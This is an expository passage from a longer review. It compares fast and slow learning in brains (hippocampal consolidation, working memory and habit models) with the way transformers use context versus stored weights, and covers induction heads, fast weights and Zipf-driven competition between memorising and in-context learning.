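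The hippocampus can store the lion at once because it uses separated codes. Each experience activates a small fraction of its cells, and each cell responds to a combination of features. For example, an experience with features A, B and C shares two of its three features with an experience that has B, C and D. If each pair of features has its own cell, the first experience activates the cells for AB, AC and BC, and the second activates those for BC, BD and CD, so they share only one cell in three. Larger combinations would separate the experiences further. Most of this separation probably happens in a part of the hippocampus called the dentate gyrus, where estimates suggest that only about 0.5 to 1% of cells are active for a given experience.

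Because its codes for different memories hardly overlap, the hippocampus can change its connections a lot to store one memory without much harm to the rest. It also strengthens the connections among cells that were active together, so that part of a pattern can bring back the whole. Seeing the watering hole is enough to bring back the memory of the lion. However, separated codes are poor at showing what experiences have in common, and the hippocampus has limited capacity.

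During rest and sleep, the hippocampus replays its stored patterns to the neocortex, which adjusts its own connections a little each time. Replay thus gives new memories the mixed practice that the network needed to learn about penguins. Eventually the neocortex can reproduce a memory without the hippocampus, a gradual transfer that psychologists call consolidation. Some memories decay in the hippocampus before the transfer is complete. The theory predicts that features shared by many events will last better than the odd details of one event, since each new event reinforces the shared features.

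Evidence for the transfer comes from amnesia. After surgeons removed much of the hippocampus and surrounding tissue from both sides of the brain of a patient known as HM, he had great difficulty remembering new events and those of the preceding weeks and months, but his older memories seemed intact. In two studies, rats that lost the hippocampus within a day of learning performed at chance, while those that lost it later did much better. The rat results are evidence against another explanation of HM's amnesia, that every experience leaves a short-lived memory in the hippocampus and a separate, more durable one elsewhere, with no transfer between them. Without transfer, the memory elsewhere could only fade, so delaying the damage should never improve what an animal remembers.

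In 1995, recordings showed that hippocampal cells that had fired together while a rat explored did so again while it slept, but there was little direct evidence that this replay reached the neocortex. By 2016, Kumaran and colleagues could cite studies in which bursts of replay, about 20 times faster than the original events, coincided with changes in neocortical activity. Other researchers had disrupted these bursts in rats and found that this impaired consolidation. It remains unclear which old memories the brain mixes with a new one. The hippocampus might replay other recent events or related ones, or the neocortex might generate patterns from knowledge it already stores.

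### When the neocortex learns quickly

In the original theory, consolidation could take years. Tse and colleagues (2007) later trained rats to find food in an arena, where the flavour a rat tasted in the start box, such as banana, told it which location held the food. The rats needed several weeks to learn six pairs of flavours and places, but then learned two new pairs from a single exposure to each. When the researchers removed the hippocampus two days later, the rats still remembered the new pairs. Rats that had learned in one arena did not learn new pairs this quickly in an unfamiliar arena.

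McClelland (2013) tested whether Rumelhart's network would do the same. Once the network knew about plants and animals, he taught it about a new bird. If the bird could fly, the network learned this quickly and kept its existing knowledge. If the bird could swim but not fly, the network learned slowly and needed interleaving. The learning rate was the same in both cases, but the weights changed much more for the flying bird.

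The learning rate only partly determines the size of a weight change, because it multiplies an error signal that depends on the rest of the network. In a trained network, the weights beyond the internal pattern for "bird" already lead to wings, feathers and flight, so the network only has to learn to activate that pattern for a new bird. A network that has learned nothing has no such pattern, and its error signals are weak and noisy. The penguin example made consolidation look slower than it has to be because it contradicted what the network knew. Kumaran and colleagues therefore revised the theory. In their version, how fast the neocortex learns depends on what it already knows, and slow learning is necessary for information that conflicts with existing knowledge.

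The rats still needed the hippocampus to learn the new pairs, and two days is enough time for a lot of replay. So the experiment shows that consolidation can be fast, but not that the neocortex can learn from one exposure on its own. Some studies have reported that patients with extensive hippocampal damage can learn an unfamiliar animal's name by inferring which picture it belongs to. This would be more direct evidence, but other researchers have had difficulty replicating it.

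### People overwrite things too

Having both a fast and a slow learning system doesn't always prevent interference. Rats have both a hippocampus and a neocortex, but French describes experiments in which they learned to expect food 40 seconds into a trial, then 8 seconds, then 40 again. They took as long to adjust the second time as the first, as if they had kept nothing from the original 40-second training. Rats that had first learned both durations together could switch back quickly.

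In *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025) looked for the same problem in people. Their 305 participants learned where each of six plants grew on a ring-shaped dial in summer and in winter. The same rule linked every plant's two positions, such as winter being 120° clockwise from summer. Participants then learned six new plants without being told that the task had changed. For one group the rule stayed the same, for another it shifted by 30°, and for a third by 180°. Finally, everyone returned to the first six plants and got feedback on the summer positions but not the winter ones.

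People initially did better on the new plants when the second rule was closer to the first. But when they returned to the old plants, those whose rule had shifted by 30° were more likely to apply the new rule than those whose rule had shifted by 180°. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in probability was 0.08 to 0.31. Neural networks trained on the same sequences of trials showed a more extreme version of this pattern. After a 30° shift they applied the new rule to the old plants, and after a 180° shift they went back to the old rule without interference.

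The networks had separate input units for every plant, so the overlap must have arisen in the hidden layer rather than in the inputs, where it arose with the sums. When the rules were similar, the networks reused the internal patterns they had learned for the first task, which saved time but changed those patterns. When the rules were very different, the networks built new patterns and left the old ones alone.

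People also differed. Some, whom the researchers call lumpers, applied one rule across the plants. They did better at the start of the second task and could predict the winter position of a plant for which they had never had winter feedback, but they suffered more interference. Others, the splitters, avoided interference and better remembered what was unique to each plant, but they generalised poorly. Holton and colleagues reproduced both profiles in networks that differed in the kind of internal patterns they formed. A preference for shared or separate codes may therefore vary between people as well as between brain regions.

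It's less clear that people had overwritten anything. A lumper who applied the second rule to an old plant may have forgotten the first rule, or may have remembered both and assumed that the newer one now applied everywhere. The conflict test on ◊ has the same limitation, since an answer based on one source doesn't prove that the other is missing.

### Working memory and slow learning

Besides the hippocampus, people have another fast system, working memory, which holds very little and loses it quickly. Anne Collins and Michael Frank (2012) studied it with a task in which people learn by trial and error which of three keys goes with each picture. Each block has between two and six pictures, a number called the set size. *Modeling decision dynamics disentangles working memory, cognitive control and reinforcement learning* explains why varying the set size helps to separate working memory from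 gradual reward learning. Working memory gets worse when people have more pictures to hold in mind and more trials between appearances of the same picture, while gradual reward learning doesn't depend on either.

Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, gives the equations. The slow process is reinforcement learning, or learning from reward. It keeps a value Q for each key with each picture, and after a choice it updates the value of the chosen key:

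Q ← Q + a(r − Q)

Here r is 1 if the choice was correct and 0 if it was wrong, and a is the learning rate. The difference r − Q is the prediction error, which is how much better or worse the result was than expected. This is the same running average as for the birds. With three keys, Q starts at 1/3. If a is 0.02, one correct choice raises Q only to about 0.35.

A policy is the set of probabilities with which a learner chooses each key. The model turns values into a policy with the formula

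π(key) = exp(βQ(key)) / Σ exp(βQ)

where the sum runs over all three keys. A large β makes the learner choose the best key nearly every time, even if its lead is modest. With Collins's value of 25, and the other two keys still at 1/3, the slow process chooses the correct key 41% of the time after one correct choice and 91% after ten.

Working memory has its own values, W, which follow the same rule with a learning rate of 1 for correct choices, so one correct choice takes W to 1 and makes the policy almost perfect. But W decays towards 1/3 each time another picture appears. If it loses a fifth of its remaining distance from 1/3 each time, working memory still chooses the correct key 99% of the time after five other trials, but only 75% after ten.

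The model mixes the two policies:

π = m × π(working memory) + (1 − m) × π(reinforcement learning)

m = ρ × min(1, K/n)

K is the number of pictures that working memory can hold, n is the set size, and ρ is how much the person relies on working memory when all the pictures fit. If K is 3 and ρ is 0.9, then m, the person's actual reliance on working memory, is 0.9 with three pictures and 0.45 with six. Ignoring forgetting, after one correct choice the person chooses correctly about 94% of the time with three pictures but only about 68% with six. After ten correct choices, the figures are 99% and 95%, because reinforcement learning has by then learned the correct choices too.

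Real learning curves have this shape. *Striatal dopamine can enhance both fast working memory, and slow reinforcement learning* reports that people improved with each presentation of a picture, and improved faster when the set of pictures was smaller. A model with only reinforcement learning could reproduce this by using a different learning rate for each set size, but it wouldn't explain why the rate changes.

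### Easy to learn, hard to keep

In *The tortoise and the hare*, Collins found that people learned associations from small sets faster than those from large sets, but did worse on them in a later test, when working memory could no longer help.

The prediction error may explain this. Suppose the brain compares each reward with an expectation based on both working memory and Q. After one correct choice with three pictures, working memory predicts a reward of 1 and has a weight of 0.9. The combined expectation is about 0.93, so another reward produces an error of only 0.07. With six pictures, the expectation is about 0.64 and the error is 0.36, so the same reward increases Q about five and a half times as much as it does with three. When working memory predicts rewards accurately early on, the slow process has little error to learn from.

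Brain recordings also suggest a trade-off between fast learning and retention. Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025), in *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks*, cite studies in which neural signals of prediction error were weaker when people could learn quickly in working memory, and this weakening predicted worse retention. They also reproduce the trade-off in a neural network. *Dual process impairments in reinforcement learning and working memory systems* supports an interaction between the two processes, because its models could not capture people's later test performance if the processes ran independently. Yoo and Collins, in *How Working Memory and Reinforcement Learning Are Intertwined*, go further and argue that the two share much of their brain circuitry and are less distinct than researchers often assume.

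### Is the slow process a habit?

Collins later came to doubt that the slow process learns from reward at all. Her 2025 paper analyses seven datasets with 594 participants in total, including children and people with schizophrenia. In six of them, every picture had one correct key and two wrong ones, and the feedback was always truthful. If people learn from their mistakes, any new error should more often be the wrong key they have tried less. People avoided their earlier mistakes when they had few pictures to learn, but mostly didn't when they had six. In two datasets, the errors they made late in learning with six pictures tended to be ones they had made before.

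Models that combined working memory with reinforcement learning couldn't reproduce this, even when their slow process ignored negative feedback altogether. Working memory still contributes a little with six pictures, and that was enough to make the models avoid old mistakes more than people did. Something had to be pulling people back towards those mistakes. The best-fitting model replaced Q with a habit strength H, which grows whenever the person presses a key, whether or not it was correct:

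H ← H + a(1 − H)

Habit strength (H) works badly as a way to learn on its own. In simulations of a choice between two options with different chances of reward, a learner with only H performed at chance. But when working memory guided some of the choices, the learner chose the better option more often, which strengthened the habit for that option. H ended up favouring the better option much as Q would have, even though H never used the reward.

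Collins found the same pattern in the seventh dataset, where feedback was sometimes misleading and averaging rewards over many trials would help. She doesn't claim to have ruled out reinforcement learning. A model combining working memory, habit and reinforcement learning also reproduced the pattern of errors, although its overall fit was worse once she allowed for its extra complexity. Learning from reward might play a larger role in other tasks.

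The retention result is also harder to explain if the slow process is purely a habit. Working memory can weaken reinforcement learning by making rewards less surprising, but the habit process, H, grows by the same rule whether or not a reward is surprising. Collins herself notes that later tests without feedback have produced results consistent with standard reinforcement learning.

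## What plays the part of each process in a neural network?

The brain may divide fast and slow learning between the hippocampus and the neocortex, but a transformer is a stack of similar layers with no obvious counterpart to either. Each layer normally has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, followed by a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Roughly, attention brings in information from the context, while the feed-forward blocks and the embeddings supply knowledge stored during training.

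### Attention

Suppose the context is "△ means 4, □ means 9, ☆ means 2" and the question is what △ means. To keep the arithmetic short, treat each symbol and its number as a single item. The network multiplies the list of numbers for each item, x, by three matrices of trained weights:

q = W_Q x, k = W_K x, v = W_V x

These are the item's query, key and value. The network compares the query from the current position with the key of every item in the context. The better a key matches, the more of that item's value goes into the output. Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, write the operation as a weighted average:

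output = Σ αᵢvᵢ, where αᵢ = exp(kᵢ·q) / Σⱼ exp(kⱼ·q)

The score kᵢ·q comes from multiplying the key and the query number by number and adding up the results. The formula for α, known as the softmax, turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. (In practice, networks usually divide the scores by the square root of the key's length first.) If the question about △ produces the query (1, 2), the shares might be:

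| Item | Key | Score | exp(score) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| △ means 4 | (1, 1) | 3 | 20.1 | 84% |
| □ means 9 | (2, −1) | 0 | 1.0 | 4% |
| ☆ means 2 | (1, 0) | 1 | 2.7 | 11% |

Let the values be (1, 0, 0) for the answer 4, (0, 1, 0) for 9 and (0, 0, 1) for 2. The output is then about (0.84, 0.04, 0.11), which is closest to the value for 4. If the message had paired △ with 9, the first item would have had the value for 9, and the output would have been closest to that value without any change to the weights.

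Each layer usually has several attention heads, which do this in parallel with their own queries, keys and values. The network keeps the keys and values of every token in the context, so this store grows with the context. In practice the context has a maximum length, and the network discards anything beyond it.

### How an induction head copies an answer

In a real sequence such as △ 4 □ 9 △, the symbols and numbers are separate tokens. The next token should be 4, but one layer of attention can't easily find it. The key for 4 depends only on the token 4 and its position, so it doesn't show that △ came just before. The last △ could match the earlier △, but copying from there would produce △ again. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) gives this as the reason the task takes two layers.

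In the first step, a head in an early layer attends from each token to the one before it and adds the previous token's identity to the numbers representing the current token. The numbers representing 4 now also encode "preceded by △", and those representing 9 encode "preceded by □".

In the second step, a head in a later layer, called the induction head, computes a query from the last △. This query matches keys containing "preceded by △", and only 4 has such a key. The head copies 4, which raises the probability of 4 as the next token. *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) describes the same process in networks trained on items and labels. Their first layer merged each item with its label, as assumed in the numerical example, and their second layer matched the item and copied the label.

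The procedure doesn't depend on what △ or 4 means, so it can work for pairings that never occurred in training.

The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) credits Elhage and colleagues (2021) with finding the head that performs the first step, in a small network with two attention layers and no feed-forward blocks. Removing induction heads from such networks impairs in-context learning. Larger models have more complicated mechanisms, and *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the evidence that induction heads matter in these models as mainly behavioural.

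Larger models contain induction heads. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) gave models with 1.7 billion parameters a random sequence twice in a row and counted the heads that, during the repeat, put an average of more than 0.3 of their attention on the token to be copied. With sequences of 128 tokens, ordinary models had 13 to 15 such heads. A redesigned model with a separate copying component had only 4 but copied better, so the number of induction heads is a poor measure of how well a model can use its context.

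Models can also copy in more than one way. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found heads that copy whole words or concepts rather than single tokens, as ordinary induction heads do. Models used these heads for tasks such as translating a word, but needed the ordinary ones to repeat nonsense. When the researchers disabled the ordinary induction heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied exactly.

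### Where stored knowledge sits

Before the first attention block, the network has only the embedding of each token and its position. In an example from Anand and colleagues, a model is likely to have memorised that "green" is usually an adjective, and the embedding can hold this. In "The child sat on the main green", the word is a noun, which the network can work out only from the other words. The embedding of ◊ could hold its link with 7 in the same way.

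Feed-forward blocks can also store facts. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) writes out the block's calculation, which, without some constant terms, is

output = Σ φ(kᵢ·x)vᵢ

Here φ is a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. As in attention, the network compares an input with a set of keys and adds up the corresponding values, weighting each by how well its key matches the input. But these keys and values are trained weights, the same for every input, whereas in attention the network computes them from the context. One key might match questions about ◊, and its value might raise the probability of 7. A block typically has four times as many of these key-value pairs as there are numbers in x.

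Mor Geva and colleagues proposed this interpretation in 2021. According to *MemoryLLM* (2026), they showed that the keys respond to particular patterns of words or meanings, and other researchers have since identified "knowledge neurons" for distinct facts. *MemoryLLM* also notes that attention has already mixed information from the context into a token by the time it reaches a feed-forward block. Researchers therefore have to search a lot of text to find what a key responds to, and the results are hard to interpret.

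*Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025) added trainable memory to different parts of a transformer. For the same number of added parameters, memory in the feed-forward blocks mostly worked better than memory elsewhere. This suggests that feed-forward blocks are a good place to store facts, but it doesn't show that every fact is stored there.

A newer result complicates this account. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, trained one-layer transformers on 4,096 invented subjects with between 2 and 16 random facts each, like people with a birthplace, an occupation and so on. In these networks, each subject's embedding came to hold all the answers about that subject, superimposed on one another, and the feed-forward block selected the one that answered the question.

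The researchers tested this by freezing the feed-forward block, drawing a new set of random facts and constructing new embeddings to encode them. Without retraining, the frozen block answered many questions about the new facts correctly, which a lookup table for the old facts couldn't have done. The errors of networks too small to learn everything also fit this account. In about four-fifths of these errors, the network gave a fact that was true of the subject but answered a different question, such as a person's occupation instead of their birthplace.

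Networks can still store facts when their embeddings aren't trained. When the researchers fixed the embeddings at random values, the networks memorised all the facts in their other weights, but they needed longer embeddings. With 16 facts per subject, they needed 512 numbers per token rather than 128.

The evidence from real language models is weaker. In five of them, researchers could often predict facts about people, companies and films from the network's internal representation of a name. This worked best a little over halfway through the layers and less well at the embeddings, which is consistent with large models assembling this information gradually. But finding a fact in a representation does not prove that the model uses it to answer. Both accounts place the facts in the weights, so both describe in-weights learning.

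### When activations are weights

In 1987, Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut proposed networks in which each connection's strength was the sum of a slow weight and a fast one. Irie and Gershman explain that the same training procedure changed both weights, but with different learning rates. Jürgen Schmidhuber went further in the early 1990s, in work usually cited to 1992, by having one network learn to change the weights of another. The first network's slow weights normally stay fixed after training, while the second network's fast weights change with every item in the input.

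In the simplest version, the fast weights form a matrix W that starts at zero. For each item, the slow network computes a key and a value, as in attention, and updates the matrix:

W ← W + vkᵀ

The term vkᵀ is a table with a row for each number in v and a column for each number in k, and each entry is the product of the two. To retrieve something, the network multiplies the matrix by a query, which gives Wq. After several items, W is the sum of all the tables, so

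Wq = (Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ)q = Σ (kᵢ·q)vᵢ

This is the attention formula with the raw scores in place of the softmax shares. For the three items in the earlier example, the rows of W are (1, 1), (2, −1) and (1, 0), and multiplying W by the query (1, 2) gives (3, 0, 1). Attention without the softmax also gives 3 × (1, 0, 0) + 0 × (0, 1, 0) + 1 × (0, 0, 1) = (3, 0, 1). *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) used this equivalence to connect the fast weights of the 1990s with a family of modern transformers that omit the softmax.

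Such a network can be described as holding "△ means 4" in its activations if it keeps a list of keys and values, or in its weights if it adds them into the matrix W as it goes. Its output is the same either way. W also changes by gradient descent, as ordinary weights do in training. If the error is defined as E = −v·(Wk), which is low when W turns the key k into something like the value v, then ∂E/∂W is −vkᵀ, and one step with a learning rate of 1 adds vkᵀ to W. *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning* (2026) also states that the update is exactly gradient descent on an objective of this type.

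Standard transformers do have the softmax, though, and it can concentrate attention on one item. If the query in the example doubles to (2, 4), the scores become 6, 0 and 2, and the softmax gives the correct item 98% of the attention instead of 84%. Without the softmax, the correct item still gets only three times the weight of the next one. To choose sharply among many items, the network needs the separate keys, which are no longer available once it has added everything into one matrix. Irie and Gershman note that, without the softmax, even an ever-growing list of keys and values is no more powerful than a matrix of fixed size. In practice, transformers without the softmax do much worse than standard ones.

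A fixed-size matrix also has trouble with corrections. If a message says that ◊ means 4 and later that it means 6, the simple update leaves both answers equally strong. Schlag and colleagues replaced it with an error-correcting rule:

W ← W + η(v − Wk)kᵀ

The network first retrieves what W already holds for the key, then stores only the difference between that and the new value. If the key has length 1 and η is 1, the 6 replaces the 4. This is the same kind of correction as the running average for the birds that can fly, except that it happens while the network reads. *Blending Complementary Memory Systems in Hybrid Quadratic-Linear Transformers* (2025) combines fast weights with ordinary attention, so that one network has both a fixed-size memory and a growing one.

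The distinction between in-context and in-weights learning can therefore rest on what happens when the context is removed, but not on which numbers are called weights. Fast weights start from zero with each new sequence, so removing the message about ◊ also removes its effect on them, while the trained link between ◊ and 7 remains.

### Two circuits that use context

A network can use context without copying from it. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences of ten symbols. A table of probabilities, called a Markov chain, generated each sequence. B might usually follow A in one table, and C might in another. They varied the number of tables used in training, then tested the networks on sequences from those tables and from new ones.

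A network can predict the next symbol by counting what has followed the current symbol so far, which works for any table. It can also identify which training table produced the sequence and use the probabilities it has stored for that table. The second method needs fewer symbols but doesn't work for new tables. A person does something similar to the second method when they hear a few words, recognise the language as Portuguese and guess the next word from their knowledge of it.

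To find out how the networks did this, the researchers cut one internal connection at a time, replacing the information it carried with an average, and measured how much the predictions changed. The networks that counted used an induction head. It found earlier occurrences of the current symbol and averaged what had come next. The networks that identified the table used a different circuit, which the researchers call a task recognition head. Its first feed-forward block converts each pair of neighbouring symbols into a code, λ. The second attention block averages these codes over the whole sequence:

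φ = (1/n) Σ λ(previous symbol, current symbol)

The second feed-forward block combines this average, called a task vector, with the latest symbol to produce the stored probabilities. The researchers took the task vector from a sequence generated by one table and inserted it while the network was processing a sequence generated by another. The network's predictions then followed the first table.

The two circuits share the first attention block, which pairs each symbol with the one before it. They differ mainly in what the second layer does with those pairs.

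Which circuit a network used depended on how many tables it had trained on. Networks trained on fewer than about 94 tables memorised them, while in those trained on more, the induction head developed first. With up to an estimated 7,000 tables, these networks would later switch to memorising if trained for long enough, but above that they probably never would. The lower limit seems to depend on which circuit develops faster. Slowing the learning of the induction circuit roughly doubled the limit, and helping the network memorise by telling it which table was in use raised the limit about tenfold. The upper limit appears to exist because a task vector can distinguish only a limited number of tables and the second feed-forward block can turn only a limited number into probabilities.

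The task recognition head uses both the context, which determines which table to use, and stored knowledge in the weights, which supplies the probabilities. A network that relies on this head does poorly on sequences from new tables, so it fails an in-context test, even though its predictions change in response to the context while its weights stay fixed. In a simplified version with a large enough task vector and enough training tables, the circuit also worked for new tables. We therefore can't tell from the type of circuit alone whether an answer comes from the context or from training. These were very small networks. Other researchers have found signs of task vectors in large language models, but Gibson and colleagues say that nobody has yet found the circuit that produces them there.

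### Hippocampus or working memory?

Chan and colleagues compare a transformer's weights to the neocortex, because both learn gradually from a lot of experience, and its context window to the hippocampus, because both hold recent associations. The comparison works well for learning, since the context window needs only one exposure to an item, and each token has its own key and value, so a new item doesn't overwrite an old one. The researchers acknowledge that the hippocampus is thought to store recent information in its connections, whereas a transformer stores it in activations, but they argue that the two can be computationally equivalent. The fast-weight calculation makes this plausible, although it leaves out the softmax.

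The comparison fits less well once a conversation ends, because a deployed language model normally has nothing like consolidation. If a thousand users each explain in separate conversations that ◊ means 4, the model will still answer 7 in the next conversation. Software can save the text and insert it into a later context, but the model then has to process it again.

*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* suggests finetuning as the missing counterpart, with training on saved experience corresponding to replay during sleep. However, someone has to collect the data and run the training, and the paper leaves open which method would work best. Its formal model separates the hippocampus from the current context. The hippocampus corresponds to a store of past experiences, and the context to a "global workspace" of temporary activity across the cortex. A transformer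 on its own has the workspace but not the store. In one example, Alice sees an apple and a banana. If she retrieves a memory that her friend Bob asked her to save the apple, that memory enters the workspace and she is more likely to eat the banana.

In *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks*, Russin and colleagues instead compare in-context learning to working memory in the prefrontal cortex. Working memory holds information in ongoing neural activity, so it better matches how a model loses its context. Models of the prefrontal cortex also need slow training before they can use their activity to infer rules, much as transformers do before they can learn in context.

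But Russin and colleagues acknowledge that their networks have no separate module like the prefrontal cortex, no recurrence (activity that feeds back into the network over time) and no hard limit on capacity. People in Collins's experiments had trouble keeping six pictures in mind, while a transformer keeps a key and a value for every token in a long document. Some of this difference may come from training, because the researchers cite work in which transformers trained on human working-memory tasks showed capacity limits. A model in ordinary use is closer to working memory in how long it keeps information, but closer to the hippocampus in how much it can hold.

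Anand and colleagues loosely compare using stored knowledge to System 1 and using context to System 2. These systems are ways of thinking rather than parts of the brain. The mechanisms in neural networks support the first comparison better than the second, because an induction head copies from the context in a single pass, with nothing that corresponds to the effort of System 2.

Using stored knowledge can take several steps. To answer "Who is the mother of the wife of x?", a network has to find x's wife before it can look up her mother. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that a one-layer network can answer long chains of such questions if it writes down each intermediate answer. The networks they designed to answer in a single pass needed a layer for every link in the chain, and either a much wider feed-forward block or much longer embeddings. Writing out the steps looks like System 2, even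 though every fact comes from the weights.

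## What makes a learner memorise instead of using context?

When the context gives the same answer throughout training, a network can either copy the answer from the context or memorise it. Both strategies bring the error to zero, so the error alone doesn't determine which one the network learns. That depends a great deal on how often the same items recur.

Researchers usually control this with a Zipf distribution. They rank M items from the commonest to the rarest and give the item of rank m the probability

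p(m) = m^(−α) / (1^(−α) + 2^(−α) + … + M^(−α))

The bottom line only makes the probabilities add up to 1, so the rule is often shortened to p(m) ∝ m^(−α). The exponent α sets the skew. At α = 0 all items are equally likely. At α = 1 the second item is half as likely as the first and the third is a third as likely, while at α = 2 those fractions are a quarter and a ninth. With 100 items, the shares are:

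| α | Commonest item | Ten commonest items |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 1 | 19% | 56% |
| 2 | 61% | 95% |
| 4 | 92% | over 99.9% |

Words in natural languages have an exponent of about 1, so a few words are very common and a great many are rare.

### Bursts, rare characters and changing labels

Before large language models, researchers who wanted a network to learn from context designed its training to require it, for example by shuffling the labels in every sequence. Language models learn to use context even though they are trained on ordinary text, which nobody designed for that purpose. Chan and colleagues suspected that some property of text was responsible. One candidate was burstiness, the tendency of a word to appear several times in one document and not at all in many others.

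Researchers trained 12-layer transformers on Omniglot characters, keeping each character's label the same throughout training. Each sequence showed eight labelled characters and asked for the label of one more. In bursty sequences, the character to be labelled appeared three times in the context, and so did one other character, so the network couldn't succeed by giving the most frequent label. The researchers drew the characters in the remaining sequences at random, so the context seldom helped. As the share of bursty sequences rose, the networks did better on the test of using context and worse on the test of recalling labels stored in their weights.

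Bursty sequences led networks to use context only when there were also many different characters. With 90% bursty sequences, Chan and colleagues raised the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, and then to 12,800 by rotating and flipping the images. As the number rose, the networks relied more on context and less on memory. Fewer exposures to each character cannot fully explain the weaker memory, because even after the same number of exposures per character, networks trained on 1,600 characters had learned the labels less well than those trained on fewer.

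Two further changes favoured the use of context. In one experiment, each character had several possible labels, and its label stayed the same within a sequence but could change between sequences, much as "bank" usually keeps one meaning within a document. In another, the drawings of each character varied more. This makes every character harder to recognise, so the researchers hadn't expected it to help, but it hurt memorising more than the use of context.

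In all these experiments the characters were equally common, and no network did well on both tests. When Chan and colleagues skewed the distribution, they found a "sweet spot" at α = 1, where networks used context and also remembered the ten most common characters. The networks did not remember the rarer characters at any level of skew, and at higher values of α they lost the ability to use context. The right data were not sufficient on their own, because recurrent networks of the same size never learned to use context on these data.

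### A race between two circuits

Reddy (2024), in *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning*, reproduced these effects in a much smaller network, with two attention layers followed by a classifier. He suggested that the network learns to memorise and to use context independently, each at its own rate, until no error is left. More classes, or more variation within a class, slows memorising. More copies of the relevant item in the context speed up the formation of an induction head.

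This would explain the sweet spot at α = 1. The network soon memorises the common classes, but the rare classes together still cause many errors, and an induction head removes those errors all at once. The error is then near zero, so memorising stops and the rare classes stay unlearned. At higher values of α, rare classes appear too seldom for their errors to matter.

The induction head is slow to start forming because its two steps are of little use separately. In Reddy's task there were 32 possible labels, eight of them in the context. The networks first learned to pick a label at random from the context, which raised their accuracy from 1 in 32 to 1 in 8. Then accuracy jumped, just as the first layer began to attend to the previous token and the second to the matching label. Learning to pick at random seems to have helped the networks learn to use context properly. When every context contained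 all the possible labels, picking at random gained nothing, and only two of six networks learned to use context properly.

Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, modelled the competition between memorising and using context mathematically. They gave each of K items one of two labels. Every context held 100 labelled items, including the item to be labelled. Networks trained on far fewer than about 10,000 items memorised them, and networks trained on far more used the context. The networks had the capacity to memorise more items but needed more time. When the researchers trained the memorising part on its own, its errors died away even with 50,000 items.

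Their simplified model adds together a vote from memory and a vote from attention. Let c be the average probability that memory gives to the wrong label, which starts at 0.5. Attention depends on two numbers, β for how sharply it picks out the matching item and w for how much that item's label counts. Both start near zero, and training changes them at the rates

dw/dt = (c/N)(e^β − c₂w)

dβ/dt = (c/N)we^β

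Here N is the number of items in the context, and c₂ is a number between 0 and 1 that also depends on what the network has memorised. Both rates are proportional to c. If memorising has reduced c from 0.5 to 0.05, attention learns at roughly a tenth of its original speed. If c reaches zero before attention has made much progress, the network never learns to use context. In this model, the two parts compete only because each learns from the error the other has left, not because they interfere with each other's weights.

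The equations also predict where the switch should happen. Since N is in the denominator, the time needed to learn to use context is proportional to N. In separate experiments, the time needed to memorise K items grew as K^0.7. The two times are equal at a threshold K* for which K*^0.7 is proportional to N, so

K* ∝ N^(1/0.7) ≈ N^1.43

In the full network, the measured exponent was 1.41, so doubling the context length meant that training needed about 2.7 times as many items before the network would use context. This is good evidence for the account, because the researchers measured the 0.7 in a network without attention.

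Near the threshold, whether a network memorises or learns to use context depends on chance, because the time it needs to learn to use context depends exponentially on the random starting value of β. Nguyen and Reddy trained about 250 networks that differed only in their random start, and nearly all of them either learned to use context fairly early or never did. They also found an intermediate step that helps networks learn to use context, similar to Reddy's. When a context happens to contain more of one label, that label is slightly more likely to be the right answer, and this weak clue pushes w in the right direction. When they removed the clue by putting exactly 50 of each label in every context, many more networks failed to learn to use context.

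A long context can slow learning more sharply in other tasks. In *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025), networks had to recall how items were paired in the context. The time they took to learn this grew as the number of pairs to the power 2.25, so doubling the pairs multiplied it by almost five.

More recent work proves a version of this competition. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, analysed a two-layer transformer that has to predict the second token of a pair. Let r be the share of questions about rare tokens, which never recur, and let v be the share of questions about common tokens in which the answer differs from the usual one. Once the network has memorised the usual answers, the average gradient that builds its induction head is multiplied by

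r + (1 − r)v

If 20% of questions concern rare tokens and 10% of the rest have unusual answers, the factor is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28, so the induction head's gradient is 28% of what it would otherwise be. With no rare tokens and no unusual answers, the gradient is zero. A second theorem covers bursts, where the relevant pair appears b times in a context full of other pairs. The gradient is then about b times as large.

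These two results account for three of Chan and colleagues' findings, on rare items, changing labels and bursts. The proofs assume idealised embeddings and a memorising circuit that has finished learning, so real language models may not match the exact factors. Musat and colleagues' networks also memorised first, whereas Nguyen and Reddy's networks with many items learned to use context first. Nguyen and Reddy's model helps reconcile these findings, because in it learning either strategy slows learning of the other. In particular, memorising slows dramatically once attention gives the right answers.

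### Choosing the more accurate source

Speed isn't the only possible explanation. The theory in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* starts from how accurate each strategy can be on a particular input. It combines a predictor g, which sees only the question, with a predictor h, which sees only the labels in the context and gives more weight to those of similar items:

prediction = s × g + (1 − s) × h

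The number s lies between 0 and 1 and can vary from input to input. The paper proves that an ordinary training procedure can learn values of s that favour whichever predictor makes the smaller error on each input.

The error of g depends on n, the number of times the learner has met the item. With C possible labels, g's error exceeds the lowest achievable error by roughly

((C − 1)/2) × (ln n)/n

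With ten labels this is about 0.21 after 100 examples and 0.004 after 10,000. The error of h doesn't shrink this way, because irrelevant labels in the context always cause some error. A learner should therefore use memory for common items and context for rare ones, and it can do both at once.

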